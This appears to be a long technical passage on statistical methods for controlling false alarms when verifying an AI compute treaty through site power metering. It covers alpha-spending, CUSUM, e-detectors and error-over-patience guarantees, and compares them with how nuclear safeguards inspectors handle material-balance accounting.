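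Since a false flag takes up perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, the parties could allow a false discovery rate well above 10%. At 50%, compliant sites would cause about two false flags a month, and the procedure would catch a lone site hiding 6 megawatts about half of the time. A fixed α of 0.2% would catch that site 55% of the time with the same average number of false flags. The procedure catches more violators only when violations are widespread. If 50 sites each hid 6 megawatts, it would catch about 45 of them and raise 41 false flags, while the fixed threshold would catch 27 and raise two.

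For a treaty with few violations, a fixed threshold is therefore about as good and much easier to explain. The parties could still choose that threshold by running the procedure on a year of trial data, and recalculate it at agreed intervals. Every operator would then know the threshold in advance, and one state's careless declarations couldn't change it mid-year.

Accusations still need the family-wise limit. A treaty body that accuses 100 sites and is wrong about ten has wronged ten operators and the governments responsible for them, whereas a list of 100 genes is useful to a researcher even if ten are false leads. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves recommend family-wise control when one error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong.

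## Dividing an error budget over the life of a treaty

In the last section's example, a 10% limit applied to each month separately still left 57% of the decade's flags false. To limit errors over the life of a treaty, the parties have to divide one error budget across time. The right division depends on whether later checks reuse earlier data and whether the treaty has an end date. The easiest case is a treaty with a fixed term and a single question, which the treaty body asks again every year as its data grow.

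### Looking again at growing data

Medical researchers dealt with this problem first. Drug trials collect results for years, and researchers check them along the way so that they can stop early if one treatment is clearly better. Each check adds another chance of finding a "significant" difference where none exists. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe tabulated the effect in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level at evenly spaced looks. The last column shows the figures if every test used entirely new data.

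| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false result, same data growing | Chance of at least one, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically certain |

The middle column rises more slowly because the looks overlap. Nine tenths of the data at the tenth look had already been used at the ninth, so the two results usually agree. But the chance of a false alarm keeps rising with each look and approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

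The simplest remedy is to use the same stricter significance level at every look. For ten looks, Pocock's level is 1.06%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. He applied this to a lymphoma trial with five looks, for which the level is 1.58%. The p-value at the last look was below 5% but above 1.58%, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. Few researchers were this careful at the time. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 investigators analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

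McPherson had published nearly the same ten-look level, 1.07%, in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, point out that he also told researchers to write the number and timing of looks into the trial's plan. This would be awkward for a treaty, because if a crisis in year four led one party to demand an extra look, the level for ten looks would no longer be right.

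### Alpha-spending

A heart trial led statisticians to drop the condition that reviews be equally spaced. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave 3,837 patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo, and a safety board planned to review the deaths seven times. At the sixth review the test statistic was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics noted that the board had met by the calendar, while the limits assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. They also asked which limit would have applied if the board had met again a month later.

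Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed alpha-spending, a rule for how much of the error budget researchers may have used by any point. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe it as a function α(t), where t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far. The function starts at zero and reaches the full budget α at t = 1. Researchers choose it in advance and can then analyze the data whenever they like.

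Two shapes are common. The first imitates limits that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed, and the second imitates Pocock's constant level:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian error falls below x standard deviations. The error exceeds z standard deviations with probability α/2, so z is 1.96 for a budget α of 5%.

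The treaty body turns spending into thresholds one look at a time. It sets the first threshold so that a compliant site would cross it with probability α(t) for that date. It sets the second so that the probability of a compliant site staying below the first threshold and then crossing the second equals the increase in α(t) since the first look. Because the second total includes the first year's data, the second threshold has to be calculated numerically, which standard software can do.

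A treaty body could cheat by looking more often when a result nears the limit. DeMets and Lan report that a determined abuser could double the error rate in the worst case. But with the common error-spending functions, even choosing the dates by the current trend inflated the error no more than could happen by accident. A treaty body could therefore add an occasional look in a crisis and still keep its promised limit on false alarms.

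### Ten yearly looks at one site

Suppose the treaty body asks whether one site's total computing since the treaty began exceeds its declarations. It uses electricity as a stand-in for computing and adds up the gaps between metered and declared power. The meter's monthly standard deviation is 2 megawatts, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.58 megawatts over one year and 0.18 megawatts over ten. The site's false-alarm budget is 5% for the ten years. The table gives the share of that budget used by the end of each year and the average excess since the start that would trigger a flag.

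| End of year | Spent, O'Brien-Fleming type | Excess that triggers a flag | Spent, Pocock type | Excess that triggers a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000006% | 3.5 MW | 0.79% | 1.4 MW |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.7 MW | 1.5% | 1.0 MW |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.1 MW | 2.1% | 0.8 MW |
| 5 | 0.56% | 0.7 MW | 3.1% | 0.6 MW |
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.5 MW | 3.9% | 0.5 MW |
| 10 | 5% | 0.3 MW | 5% | 0.4 MW |

An operator who secretly runs 1.5 megawatts of equipment from the first day, enough for about 1,100 chips, has a 57% chance of being flagged after one year under the Pocock type. Under the O'Brien-Fleming type, the chance is about 1 in 4,000 after one year, rising to 29% at the second look and 86% at the third. The O'Brien-Fleming type does better against a small violation that lasts the whole term, with about a 70% chance of detecting 0.4 megawatts hidden for ten years, compared with about 60% for the Pocock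 type.

Doctors have good reasons to be strict early in a trial. DeMets and Lan mention that the first patients may not resemble later ones and that early results rest on few deaths. The O'Brien-Fleming limits also make the final test only slightly stricter. With five looks, the last limit is 2.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a trial with a single analysis.

A treaty has more to lose from a slow start, because a secret training run in the first year does as much harm as one in the tenth. The difference between the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock types grows when 1,000 sites share the 5%, leaving each with 0.005%. At the first yearly look, the O'Brien-Fleming type would flag an average excess only if it reached about 7.4 megawatts, or some 5,300 hidden chips, while the Pocock type would flag one of 2.5 megawatts, or about 1,800 chips. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential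 clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) also mentions a linear function, α(t) = α × t, which spends the same amount every year and is much easier to explain to a parliament.

All these thresholds assume that the meter is right on average. Over ten years, a meter that reads half a megawatt too high would push a compliant site past every limit in the bottom row.

### A new question each month

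The monthly check in the reference example tests whether the site drew more power than it declared that month. Each check uses new data, so the alpha-spending thresholds above don't apply. Those thresholds are lenient because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. If the treaty body used Pocock's 1.06% level for ten monthly checks, the chance of at least one false flag would be 10% instead of 5%. It needs to divide the budget among the checks, for example equally, as in the Bonferroni correction.

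A running total and separate yearly checks catch different violators. Suppose an operator complies for eight years and then hides 1.5 megawatts for the last two. The eight clean years dilute the excess in the running total, and the O'Brien-Fleming limits catch it a little under half the time. Ten yearly checks, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, catch it 76% of the time. If an operator instead hides 0.4 megawatts in all ten years, the yearly checks catch it only about 26% of the time, far less often than the running total does. The parties could split the error budget between the two methods, and by Boole's inequality the overall chance of a false alarm would stay within 5%.

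### When the treaty has no end date

A ten-year error budget doesn't specify what false-alarm rate to allow in year eleven. The simplest option is to keep the monthly rate constant. If the budget is 5% over ten years, the chance of a false flag anywhere in the regime is about 0.04% a month. At that rate, the accumulated chance is 22% after fifty years and 39% after a hundred, and a false flag is eventually certain.

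To keep the total within 5% for ever, the monthly shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. A standard choice gives month t the share

6α/(π²t²)

An error budget can be divided over an unlimited number of months by giving month k a share of 6/(π²k²), because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to π²/6. This schedule uses 61% of the budget in the first month and 95% in the first year, when operators are still learning how to fill in declarations.

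Other series shrink more gently. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores geometric series, in which each share is a fixed fraction of the one before. The requirements still have to tighten eventually, but a geometric series can be designed to postpone this. The next table compares both series with an equal split over ten years, for 1,000 sites and a 5% budget. In its geometric series, each month's share is 1% smaller than the last.

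| Month | Equal shares for ten years | Shares of 6α/(π²t²) | Geometric shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 MW | 8.0 MW | 9.8 MW |
| 120 | 9.9 MW | 11.8 MW | 10.2 MW |
| 600 | no budget left | 12.8 MW | 11.9 MW |

With inverse-square shares, the thresholds rise slowly, but the chance of detecting a hidden 12 megawatts falls from 98% in the first month to 55% in month 120, so a patient violator would wait. The later shares also require false-alarm rates of a few in a billion per site, which are too low for any trial to confirm.

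Some arms control treaties, such as New START, run for a fixed term that the parties can extend. If every ten-year term has its own 5% error budget, the chance of at least one false flag in four terms is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Limiting that chance to 5% over all forty years would reduce each term's budget to 1.3%, which raises the threshold in the reference example only from 9.9 to 10.4 megawatts.

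Whether the parties should count false-alarm risk across terms depends on what they want to know. Governments deciding whether to renew care about the future, and after ten years without a false alarm, the risk over the next ten is again 5%. A state that expects to remain a member for two generations has reason to care about the 19%. Extensions complicate the budget. The United States and Russia extended New START by five years in 2021, and a treaty body that had used its whole error budget by year ten would have had none left for the extra five. Keeping the old monthly rate would have raised the total risk to about 7.4%. Nuclear inspectors set yearly limits, as the next section describes, which leaves the question of lifetime risk open.

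### Average run length and running totals

Engineers who monitor factories have long accepted that a monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so they control the average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. For independent monthly checks, this is 1/α months, where α is the probability of a false alarm at each check. One site checked at 1% would therefore average 100 months to its first false alarm, while 1,000 such sites together would average barely more than one month.

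A regime that averages ten years between false alarms still has a 10% chance of one within the first 13 months, if the monthly risk is constant.

The best-known method built around this measure is the CUSUM, the same kind of running total that England's hospital regulator used. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to the statistician E. S. Page and gives the general form. Each month, the treaty body calculates how many times more likely the reading would be if the site were hiding a stated load than if it complied. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total, which again never falls below zero, so years of compliance can't mask a later violation.

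When the power meter is used to test for a hidden load of 3 megawatts, or 1.5 standard deviations, a reading z standard deviations above the declared power adds 1.5z − 1.125 to the running total. At a site that declares 100 megawatts, successive readings of 103, 106, 101 and 104 megawatts would bring the total to 1.1, 4.5, 4.1 and 6.0.

Halme and Koivunen guarantee an average run length of at least e^b if the alarm sounds when the total exceeds b. A longer run length delays detection, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. To expect at most one false flag in ten years over 1,000 sites, each site needs an average run length of about 120,000 months, so b is 11.7.

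At that setting, the CUSUM would flag a hidden 3 megawatts after about ten months. Separate monthly checks with the same average run length would need a threshold of 8.6 megawatts and would have a 0.25% chance of catching the same violation each month, so detection would take 33 years on average. A CUSUM tuned to 6 megawatts would detect a violation of that size in about three months, compared with about ten for separate checks. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add about two months to the CUSUM's delay for 3 megawatts.

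A small, lasting meter error can also cause false flags, because the CUSUM responds to it as it would to a small, lasting violation. If the meter reads 2 megawatts too high, the CUSUM tuned to 3 megawatts rises by an average of 0.375 a month even though the site complies, and it crosses the limit after about 31 months. If 50 of the 1,000 meters had this fault, nearly all 50 sites would get false flags within the decade, whereas the parties had planned for one false flag. The parties could reduce the problem by tuning the CUSUM to larger violations, but it would then detect small ones more slowly.

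### Budgets that refill after a flag

Another group of methods is designed to limit the share of flags that are false over an unlimited sequence of tests. Dean Foster and Robert Stine published the first of them, alpha-investing, in 2008. The tester starts with an error budget, called wealth. A test at level α that raises no flag reduces the wealth by α/(1 − α), and a test that raises a flag increases it by a fixed amount. If the wealth starts at 5% and each test is run at the 1% level, just under 1% remains after four tests without a flag. A flag might then add 5%.

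LORD, a method by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, sets each test's significance level according to the time since past flags. It uses a sequence of shares that add up to one, such as the inverse-square shares above, which starts again after every flag. When the p-values are independent, the expected proportion of false alarms among all flags so far stays within the chosen limit.

Suppose the treaty body uses LORD once a month on one state's total discrepancy across 500 sites, which has a standard deviation of about 45 megawatts. It sets a 10% limit and puts half of that into the opening budget. If no flag has occurred before month 25, the total must reach about 174 megawatts that month to raise one. If there was a flag in month 24, about 84 megawatts is enough in month 25.

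Refilling the error budget after each discovery makes sense in a laboratory, where one discovery suggests that others are near. In a treaty, a flag caused by a careless declaration would make the state's next flag far easier to trigger, and so would a false flag, because the method refills the budget after any flag, whatever its cause. If the state never triggers a flag, the significance levels shrink exactly as they do for the treaty with no end date, and late violations become hard to detect. For a regime in which most parties comply, the refilling budget adds little and gives the parties another thing to argue about.

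### Why every lasting monitor eventually raises a false alarm

The parties can keep a monitor equally sensitive forever or keep the total chance of a false alarm small, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that no method can do both. They consider many streams of data, such as one per site, each of which may change at some unknown time or never. The user may stop and report at any moment, using all the data seen so far.

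When no stream ever changes, a monitor with a finite average run length will still certainly raise an alarm at some point. A user who waits for that alarm and reports it makes an entirely false report, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate at that moment are both 100%. This is true however long the average run length is, even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations on average.

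The argument assumes that the user picks the worst moment. This is realistic, because governments would send an inquiry when an alarm sounds, not at a date fixed years earlier.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams with no changes and applied a method that holds the false discovery rate to 5% at each fixed time. At the three times they checked, the rate was between 4.7% and 5.4%, consistent with that limit. But when they stopped each run at its first alarm, 91% of the runs produced a false report within 400 observations.

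### Error per month of waiting

An alternative measure, called error over patience, divides the error at the moment of stopping by the expected monitoring time. It is the largest value of this ratio over all stopping rules with a finite expected time and all patterns of change. If the measure is at most β, a user who expects to monitor for at most B months has an error of at most β × B. Parties with an error budget q for a term of B months therefore set β = q/B.

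The error budget can be a family-wise error rate, a false discovery rate or an expected number of falsely flagged streams. The last suits a treaty best because the parties can state it as an easily understood limit, such as "one site falsely flagged every ten years".

The method uses e-values. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the site complies. It works like the payoff from a one-dollar bet that the site is cheating, at odds that give the bettor no gain on average if the site complies. Because the average is at most 1, a compliant site has at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more.

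For a hidden load of 6 megawatts, or 3 standard deviations, the e-value of one monthly reading is e^(3z − 4.5), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the declared load. At a site that declares 100 megawatts, the e-value is about 0.01 for a reading of 100 megawatts, 1 for 103, and about 90 for 106.

An e-detector turns this into a monitor for a change that could begin in any month. The bettor adds one new dollar every month and leaves all the winnings in the next bet:

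M(t) = (M(t − 1) + 1) × L(t)

Here L(t) is the month's e-value and M starts at zero. If the site complies, M grows by at most 1 a month on average, so its expected value after 120 months is at most 120. Formally, an e-detector is a process whose expected value at any stopping time, if the site complies, is at most the expected stopping time. This version is an old method called Shiryaev-Roberts, and an exponentiated CUSUM is also an e-detector.

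### The threshold for 1,000 sites

The simplest rule that Dandapanthula and Ramdas offer for K streams flags every site whose detector reaches K/β. In the reference example, K is 1,000 and β is 1/120 (one expected false site in 120 months), so the threshold is 1,000 × 120 = 120,000.

Over a ten-year term, a compliant site's pot has an expected value of at most 120 dollars when it first reaches the 120,000-dollar threshold or when the term ends, whichever is sooner. The chance that it reaches the threshold is therefore at most one in a thousand. Across 1,000 sites, the expected number falsely flagged is at most one.

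Suppose a site that declares 100 megawatts reads 106, 105 and 107 in three successive months. The pot is 90 dollars after the first reading, about 1,800 after the second and about 740,000 after the third, which triggers a flag. If each month were checked separately with the same error budget, a single reading would have to reach 108.6 megawatts to trigger one.

A site's pot doesn't depend on any other site's reading. It takes at least 360 months on average for three sites to be falsely flagged, however many other sites cheat. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also offer a version built on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, in which several strong cases lower the threshold for the next one. This version finds more violations when they are widespread, but it gives compliant sites a weaker guarantee against false flags. If up to nine sites cheat, the guaranteed average wait for the first false flag is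 a tenth as long as when every site complies.

Neither version requires the sites to be independent, which removes one of the main worries about shared firmware. But a compliant site's average payoff must stay at or below 1, given everything already known from all sites. If one site's meter revealed next month's reading at another, a user who watched both could choose a stopping time that broke the guarantee. A firmware fault missing from the noise model would also break it, by raising the average payoff at the affected sites above 1.

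### What a lifetime promise costs

An error-over-patience guarantee permits more error the longer the treaty lasts. A limit of one false site per ten years allows four in forty, and a monitor with this guarantee will eventually raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a version that keeps ordinary error control indefinitely. Instead of adding a full dollar every month, the bettor divides a single dollar over all future months, for example by adding 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars in month t. If every site complies, the expected pot then never exceeds one dollar, and a 5% error budget gives at least a 95% chance that no site is ever falsely flagged.

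The drawback is that a violation that starts late begins with a small stake. The evidence from month t has to be t(t + 1) times stronger to reach the same threshold. The table shows the effect for the power meter, using the approximation that delay equals the logarithm of the required evidence divided by its average monthly growth. Each detector is tuned to the violation it is meant to detect, and the last column covers an operator who hides 6 megawatts for three months and then stops.

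| Promise for all 1,000 sites together | Evidence needed from the violation | Delay for 3 MW | Delay for 6 MW | Chance of catching 6 MW for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false site expected per ten years | 120,000 | 10 months | 2.6 months | 64% |
| 0.05 false sites expected per ten years | 2.4 million | 13 months | 3.3 months | 41% |
| 5% chance of any false flag, ever; violation begins in month 120 | 290 million | 17 months | 4.3 months | 13% |
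| The same; violation begins in month 480 | 4.6 billion | 20 months | 4.9 months | 5% |

A fixed limit on the chance of any false alarm over the treaty's whole life delays detection of a years-long violation by less than a year, but it removes almost all the chance of detecting a three-month training run. Short runs are the harder problem for a treaty on AI, so a constant false-alarm rate that the parties review at each renewal looks like the better choice. At a rate of one false alarm per ten years, separate monthly checks would catch the three-month run about 26% of the time.

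### Simulations and limits

In their main experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested each method on 100 streams, with up to 400 observations and a 5% error budget, and recorded its first report. In the runs with changes, 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. With no changes, each of their two methods made a false report in 2.7% of runs. When 50 streams changed, the Benjamini-Hochberg version reported after about 29 further observations, compared with 38 or 39 for the older method once they had corrected it for repeated use.

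A second experiment measured how long each method took to identify 80% of the changed streams. The "per-stream" method uses a separate detector for each stream and corrects for time but not for the number of streams.

| Method | False alarm within 400 observations, no changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg version | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
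| Fixed threshold K/β | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Per-stream | 97% | 61 | 68 |

The fixed threshold is slower when many streams change, but a treaty that most parties keep would rarely be in that position.

Methods that detect only whether any stream has changed, without identifying which, can be much faster. With 25 of 50 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, one such method raised an alarm after 8 observations, while the Benjamini-Hochberg version took 27 at about the same average run length. With only 5 changed streams, they took 37 and 44 observations. A treaty body could use the faster kind of method to watch a whole state and the Benjamini-Hochberg version to decide which sites to ask about.

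Some Bayesian methods assume a probability that a change occurs at each time, and they reported sooner when changes followed that assumption. One took 26 observations instead of 53. When no changes occurred, the same method made a false report in 95% of runs. A treaty body can't know in advance how often states cheat, so relying on such an assumption is risky.

The experiments also tested heavy-tailed noise, which makes strict thresholds on single readings unreliable. The remedy was to bet only on whether each reading was above or below its expected value. A reading above multiplies the pot by 1.5 and a reading below halves it, so an extreme outlier counts no more than a slightly high reading. The false discovery rate stayed well below 5%, even when the streams were correlated.

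For the power meter, though, this bet is slow, because a CUSUM built on it would need 29 high readings in a row to reach 120,000, however large the hidden load. The bet also assumes that a compliant site's errors are symmetric around zero, so a meter that always reads high would still cause false flags.

The guarantees cover only the sites flagged at the moment of reporting, so a site whose detector has fallen back below the threshold no longer counts. The ten-year argument above fills this gap for the fixed threshold, because it covers each site's first crossing, but it doesn't carry over to the Benjamini-Hochberg version. The theory also assumes that each stream changes at most once, which excludes an operator who cheats, stops and starts again, as well as a site that the treaty body clears and puts back under monitoring. Dandapanthula and Ramdas say that covering repeated changes would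 require them to account for errors that accumulate over successive decisions. A treaty that runs for decades will need that extension, since its inspectors will clear many sites and go on watching them.

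## How nuclear material accounting limits false alarms

Nuclear inspectors have returned to the same plants year after year since the 1960s, resolving small discrepancies and then monitoring the same equipment again. They usually set the chance of a false alarm for one plant and one year at a time, and have argued for decades about how many checks to make within that year.

### The material balance

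An inspector checks a plant's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

balance = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nothing has gone missing and every measurement is exact, the balance is zero. A plant that handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, should get exactly zero, so any other result means a mistake in the books or a missing item. A plant that processes powder, liquid or gas has to weigh and sample its material, and the errors in those measurements almost always leave a remainder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) calls this remainder "material unaccounted for" in its glossary of safeguards terms. A negative remainder means the plant appears to have gained material.

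Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 800, ships 790 and finds 105 in stock at the end, leaving a balance of 5 kilograms. Whether that is alarming depends on the standard deviation of the balance, σ. Inspectors calculate σ by combining the measurement errors in all four quantities. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects a σ of about 0.5% of the material processed, which here is 4 kilograms. It expects 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants and 1% for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel.

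The IAEA compares losses with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes a common goal of a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.65σ. A loss must exceed this threshold by another 1.65σ for 95% of readings to cross it, so σ can be at most 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. The example plant's σ is 4 kilograms, so at that threshold it has only a 64% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms.

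Percentage errors are a particular problem at large plants. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a σ of 1% is 80 kilograms. The yearly balance alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if at least 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, were taken. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and other measures that don't depend on weighing.

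### Two to three standard deviations

The alarm threshold is usually between 2σ and 3σ, according to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues). This rule assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian curve, which is plausible because each balance combines many separate measurements. The European Commission's inspectors, who work under the Euratom treaty, use both ends of the range. An operator has to explain a balance beyond 2σ, and has to investigate and write a report on one beyond 3σ (Abbas and Peerani, 2023, *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation*). At the example plant, those limits are 8 and 12 kilograms.

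If inspectors test only for losses, a compliant plant's apparent loss exceeds 2σ in 2.3% of balances and 3σ in 0.13%. These rates double if inspectors also question apparent gains. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises with the number of balances the plant strikes. The table treats successive balances as independent.

| Balances in a year | Threshold | Chance of a false flag, losses only | Chance of a false flag, losses and gains |
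|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 2σ | 24% | 43% |
| 365 | 3σ | 39% | 63% |

A daily check at the strict threshold therefore produces more false flags than a monthly check at the lenient one. To keep the yearly chance of a false flag at 5% when testing only for losses, the plant would need a threshold of 2.63σ for monthly balances and 3.63σ for daily ones.

Euratom also compares the balance with the plant's throughput, and this test can be much stricter. In Abbas and Peerani's example, inspectors would ask the operator of a plutonium fuel plant to investigate and explain a balance above 0.5% of yearly throughput. But 0.5% is also the σ that the IAEA expects at such a plant. A compliant plant that only just met that standard would exceed the limit in about a third of years, with either an apparent loss or an apparent gain.

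Inspectors also have to estimate σ from past data, and too low an estimate causes extra false alarms. Burr and colleagues examine this problem for a related test that compares an operator's declared amounts with the inspectors' measurements. With ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and equal random and systematic errors, a threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of staying within that limit, inspectors would need a threshold of 2.94. If the systematic error were four times the random one, they would need 4.23, because three inspections provide little information about an error that changes only between inspections.

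### Why successive balances are correlated

The closing stock for March is the opening stock for April. If the staff measure that stock 1 kilogram too low, the March balance shows a false loss of 1 kilogram and the April balance shows a false gain of 1 kilogram. This makes consecutive balances negatively correlated.

Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If the scale that weighs shipments always reads slightly low, every month shows a small loss.

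Bonner and colleagues calculate the correlations between monthly material balances in a small plant that takes in 4 kilograms a month, with random and systematic errors of 1% each. If the plant holds 40 kilograms in stock, errors in measuring the stock dominate. Neighbouring balances then have a correlation of −0.48, and balances further apart are almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. If the plant holds only 4 kilograms, systematic errors in receipts and shipments matter more, so the correlation is 0.17 for neighbouring months and 0.33 for other pairs. In a third case, with a systematic error of 2%, the correlations are 0.58 and 0.67. The paper lists a stock of 40 kilograms for this case, but its formula gives those correlations only for a stock of 4 kilograms.

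These correlations change how errors add up over a year:

| Plant | σ of one monthly balance | σ of the year's total if months were independent | Actual σ of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg in stock | 0.57 kg | 1.98 kg | 0.91 kg |
| 4 kg in stock | 0.10 kg | 0.34 kg | 0.71 kg |
| 4 kg in stock, systematic error doubled | 0.14 kg | 0.48 kg | 1.37 kg |

At the plant with the large stock, eleven of the stocktaking errors cancel because each affects both the closing stock of one month and the opening stock of the next. Only the errors in the first and last stocktakings affect the year's total. At the other two plants, a systematic error shifts the total in the same direction every month, so the total is less certain than it would be if the monthly errors were independent.

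The 24% chance of a false flag from twelve monthly balances changes little at the first plant, staying between 24% and 27%. At the third plant it falls to about 12%, because months with false flags tend to cluster.

### More balances or one total

If inspectors hold the yearly false-alarm probability fixed, their best test against a diverter who removes material slowly, in the pattern hardest to detect, uses only the total for the year. Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed this, as did Avenhaus later with Morton Canty. In the 1980s, some safeguards specialists expected monthly balances to detect diversion better than a yearly balance, because each monthly balance covers less material and has a smaller σ, which makes a sudden loss stand out.

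The argument can be set out as a contest. The diverter wants to remove an amount M over the year and chooses how much to take each month. The list of monthly losses is λ, and the twelve observed balances are x. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each balance and how the balances vary together. If the inspectors knew λ, a standard theorem, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, would give them the most sensitive test possible. They would compute λᵀΣ⁻¹x, a weighted sum of the balances, and raise an alarm if it was too large. Their detection probability would be

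Φ(√(λᵀΣ⁻¹λ) − z)

where Φ is the Gaussian probability used earlier and z is 1.65 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The diverter therefore looks for the λ that makes λᵀΣ⁻¹λ as small as possible while the losses still add up to M. The solution is to make each month's loss proportional to the sum of that month's row in Σ, which measures how strongly the month's error moves with the errors of the whole year. When the inspectors put this λ into their formula, every balance gets the same weight, so their best test simply adds up the balances. The detection probability is then

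Φ(M/σ_total − z)

where σ_total is the standard deviation of the year's total.

Neither side can improve its position by changing its choice alone. No test can do better than the total against this pattern of losses. If the inspectors use the total, the diverter gains nothing by choosing a different pattern, because the total depends only on M.

At the plant with 40 kilograms in stock, the worst case for the inspectors is a diverter who takes about a quarter of M in the first month, another quarter in the last, and about 5% in each of the other ten. Errors in the opening and closing stocktakings help hide the larger losses in the first and last months. At the plant with 4 kilograms in stock, the diverter in the worst case takes almost the same amount each month.

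The result assumes that the errors are Gaussian, that the inspectors know Σ, and that the diverter knows the plant's errors well enough to fit the losses to them. Most importantly, it assumes that a detection in December is as good as one in January.

Plutonium losses need to be detected quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. If someone diverts 8 kilograms in January, a test at the end of December may come eleven months too late. According to Bonner and colleagues, the proof's proponents conceded that frequent accounting detects losses sooner and catches abrupt ones better.

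### Sequential tests

Researchers responded with tests for both sudden and slow losses. Most use Page's test, the CUSUM described in the previous section. A plant can run two of these tests at once, one tuned to each kind of loss, and set their thresholds so that together they stay within the yearly false-alarm limit.

Inspectors usually test adjusted balances. For each month, they predict the balance from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction and divide by the remaining uncertainty. At the plant with the large stock, an apparent loss in March makes an apparent gain in April likely, so the inspectors allow for that gain before they judge April. The adjusted balances are independent, so the thresholds depend only on the number of months, not on the plant. The predictions also improve as data accumulate, which helps inspectors detect a late diversion.

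Bonner and colleagues simulated a year 100,000 times to estimate how often each test detects various losses. The table shows some of their results for the first two plants. Losses are in multiples of the σ of one monthly balance, so the same multiple means more plutonium at the plant with the larger stock. The last column shows how often a single test of the year's total would detect each loss at a 5% false-alarm rate, calculated directly from their covariance matrices.

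| Plant and loss | Each month tested separately | Two running totals, adjusted balances | One test of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg in stock: 0.3σ every month | 7% | 74% | 73% |
| 40 kg in stock: 3σ in month 6 | 58% | 98% | 60% |
| 40 kg in stock: 3σ in month 12 | 58% | 80% | 60% |
| 40 kg in stock: 1σ in each of months 6 to 9 | 15% | about 100% | 81% |
| 4 kg in stock: 0.3σ every month | 7% | 10% | 13% |
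| 4 kg in stock: 3σ in month 6 | 60% | 76% | 11% |
| 4 kg in stock: 3σ in month 12 | 60% | 79% | 11% |
| 4 kg in stock: 1σ in each of months 6 to 9 | 18% | 20% | 14% |

The first row is consistent with the proof because an even loss isn't the worst pattern at that plant. If the diverter took the same yearly amount in the worst pattern, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate could have more than a 73% chance of detecting the loss.

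At the second plant, a single test of the year's total is a poor way to find a sudden loss, because a year of systematic error hides it. None of the methods reliably detects a steady loss of 0.3σ a month. That loss adds up to about 0.35 kilograms over the year, half the σ of the total, and even a test designed for that exact pattern detected it only 15% of the time. Closing the books more often can't fix this, so the plant would need better calibration.

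Bonner and colleagues found no test that was best in all cases. A pair of running totals looks like the most sensible choice for a plant where both slow and sudden diversion matter, because it is only slightly worse at detecting slow diversion and much better at detecting sudden diversion.

### The IAEA's goals and workload

The IAEA's inspection goals for each plant include a quantity goal, which covers the loss of a significant quantity over the whole balance period, and a timeliness goal, which covers abrupt diversion during the year. More recent plans set targets for each state as a whole.

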